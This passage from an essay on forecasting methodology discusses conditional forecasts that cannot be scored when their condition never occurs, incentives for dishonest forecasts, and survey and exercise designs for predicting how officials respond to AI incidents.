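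### Forecasts whose condition never occurs

If no AI incident ever stops a bank's payments, nobody will find out whether 29% was a good forecast. Metaculus scores only the half of a conditional pair whose condition came true, which can reward forecasters for dishonesty.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example that fits the bank. Suppose the ministry can ask for a software patch, which has a 50% chance of restoring payments within a day, or a return to an older model, which has a 25% chance. It picks whichever option its adviser rates higher, and pays the adviser for accuracy. An honest adviser has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. An adviser who falsely gives the patch a 20% chance and correctly gives the older model 25% steers the ministry to the older model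 and has an expected score of 0.19. Because the ministry never tries the patch, the false forecast doesn't hurt the adviser's score, but it halves the chance of restoring payments within a day.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot generally prevent this when the forecast influences which condition occurs. One of their remedies is to reward the adviser for both accuracy and the ministry's success.

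Even when a condition occurs, the difference between the two forecasts may be too small to trust. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of five American indicators, each conditional on whether Donald Trump won that year's election. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, a review by an Open Philanthropy staff member, reports that two of the five beat chance when the 2022 results came in. Forecasters expected the United States to rank about 20th in the World Happiness Report if Trump won and about 18th if not. It ranked 15th, so the error was about twice the difference between the conditions. Likewise, an adviser whose past forecasts typically missed by 10 points should put little weight on a 4-point difference between forecasts for a company that reports an incident and one that doesn't.

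Some checks on conditional forecasts work even if the condition never occurs. Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019), in *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*, tested whether economic forecasters who revised their interest rate assumptions also adjusted the rest of their forecasts to match, and found no strong evidence of systematic bias. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. The first check can detect inconsistent forecasts, and the second gives forecasters a reason to take distant questions seriously, but a group could pass both and still be wrong.

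### Studies that would test prediction

Researchers can learn more from a scenario survey if they also measure something respondents do, as Kmetty and Stefkovics did with data donation in Hungary. For example, after asking inspectors whether they would use a new system for reporting AI incidents, a researcher could invite them to join a pilot and count who registers. Registering takes only a few minutes, so it would be weak evidence of whether an inspector would issue a suspension order, but it would be better evidence than another stated opinion.

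Researchers don't have to wait for a crisis if they ask about decisions that are already scheduled. The Swiss parliamentary study and the survey before the Middleborough tax vote both had a real result to compare with the answers. Researchers could ask members of a legislative committee how they expect to vote on an AI bill due in three months, and what they think the committee will do. The prediction about the committee is closer to what a forecaster needs, and the vote would show which answer was more accurate.

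The question about the committee matters because people's wishes and expectations can differ. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts, including some policymakers, over two rounds. The experts rated separately how desirable and how probable certain policies were, and they considered some of the most desirable ones, such as greater citizen participation, less probable.

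Each question also had a text field, and the researchers used the comments from the first round to design the second. A survey of officials could likewise begin by asking, without listing options, how the government might take a model out of use. If 20 of 100 officials mentioned export controls, the adviser would have some basis for the 0.1 chance of another route, and the next questionnaire could include that option. However, only 29 of the 203 invited experts took part, and busy officials may be even less willing to write out their answers.

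Repeating a survey after an event can show whether people change their minds as they expected to. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this with their participants once the 2030 questions resolve. After a real AI incident, researchers could return to the officials they surveyed and ask what they recommended, what their department did and which options they had not thought of. Someone who has just supported a suspension may sincerely believe they always would have, so researchers need the original answers on file. They also need a comparison group that did not take the first survey, in case answering it influenced what officials did.

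When organisers of an exercise register predictions in advance, each prediction should name an event, an actor and a deadline. For example, they could predict that a ministry will suspend an AI model within a month of an incident that stops a bank's payments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) shows how specific forecasting questions can be. The researchers gave AI models the registered plans of 39 economics papers, without the results, and had them turn the plans into 14,103 questions. Most questions specified the intervention, the outcome, the people studied and the unit of measurement. These questions were about experiments, but a tabletop exercise could produce a short list in the same form.

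Metaculus worked with the Future of Life Institute to combine four scenarios of the world in 2030 with probability forecasts by professional forecasters and subject experts. The aim was to identify policies that would reduce the risk from AI. Organisers of crisis exercises could test whether playing improves forecasts by asking players for probabilities before and after the game, and asking similar people who only read the same written scenario for theirs. If the players' later forecasts were no more accurate than the readers', the game would not have improved the forecast, even if the players had learned a lot from it.
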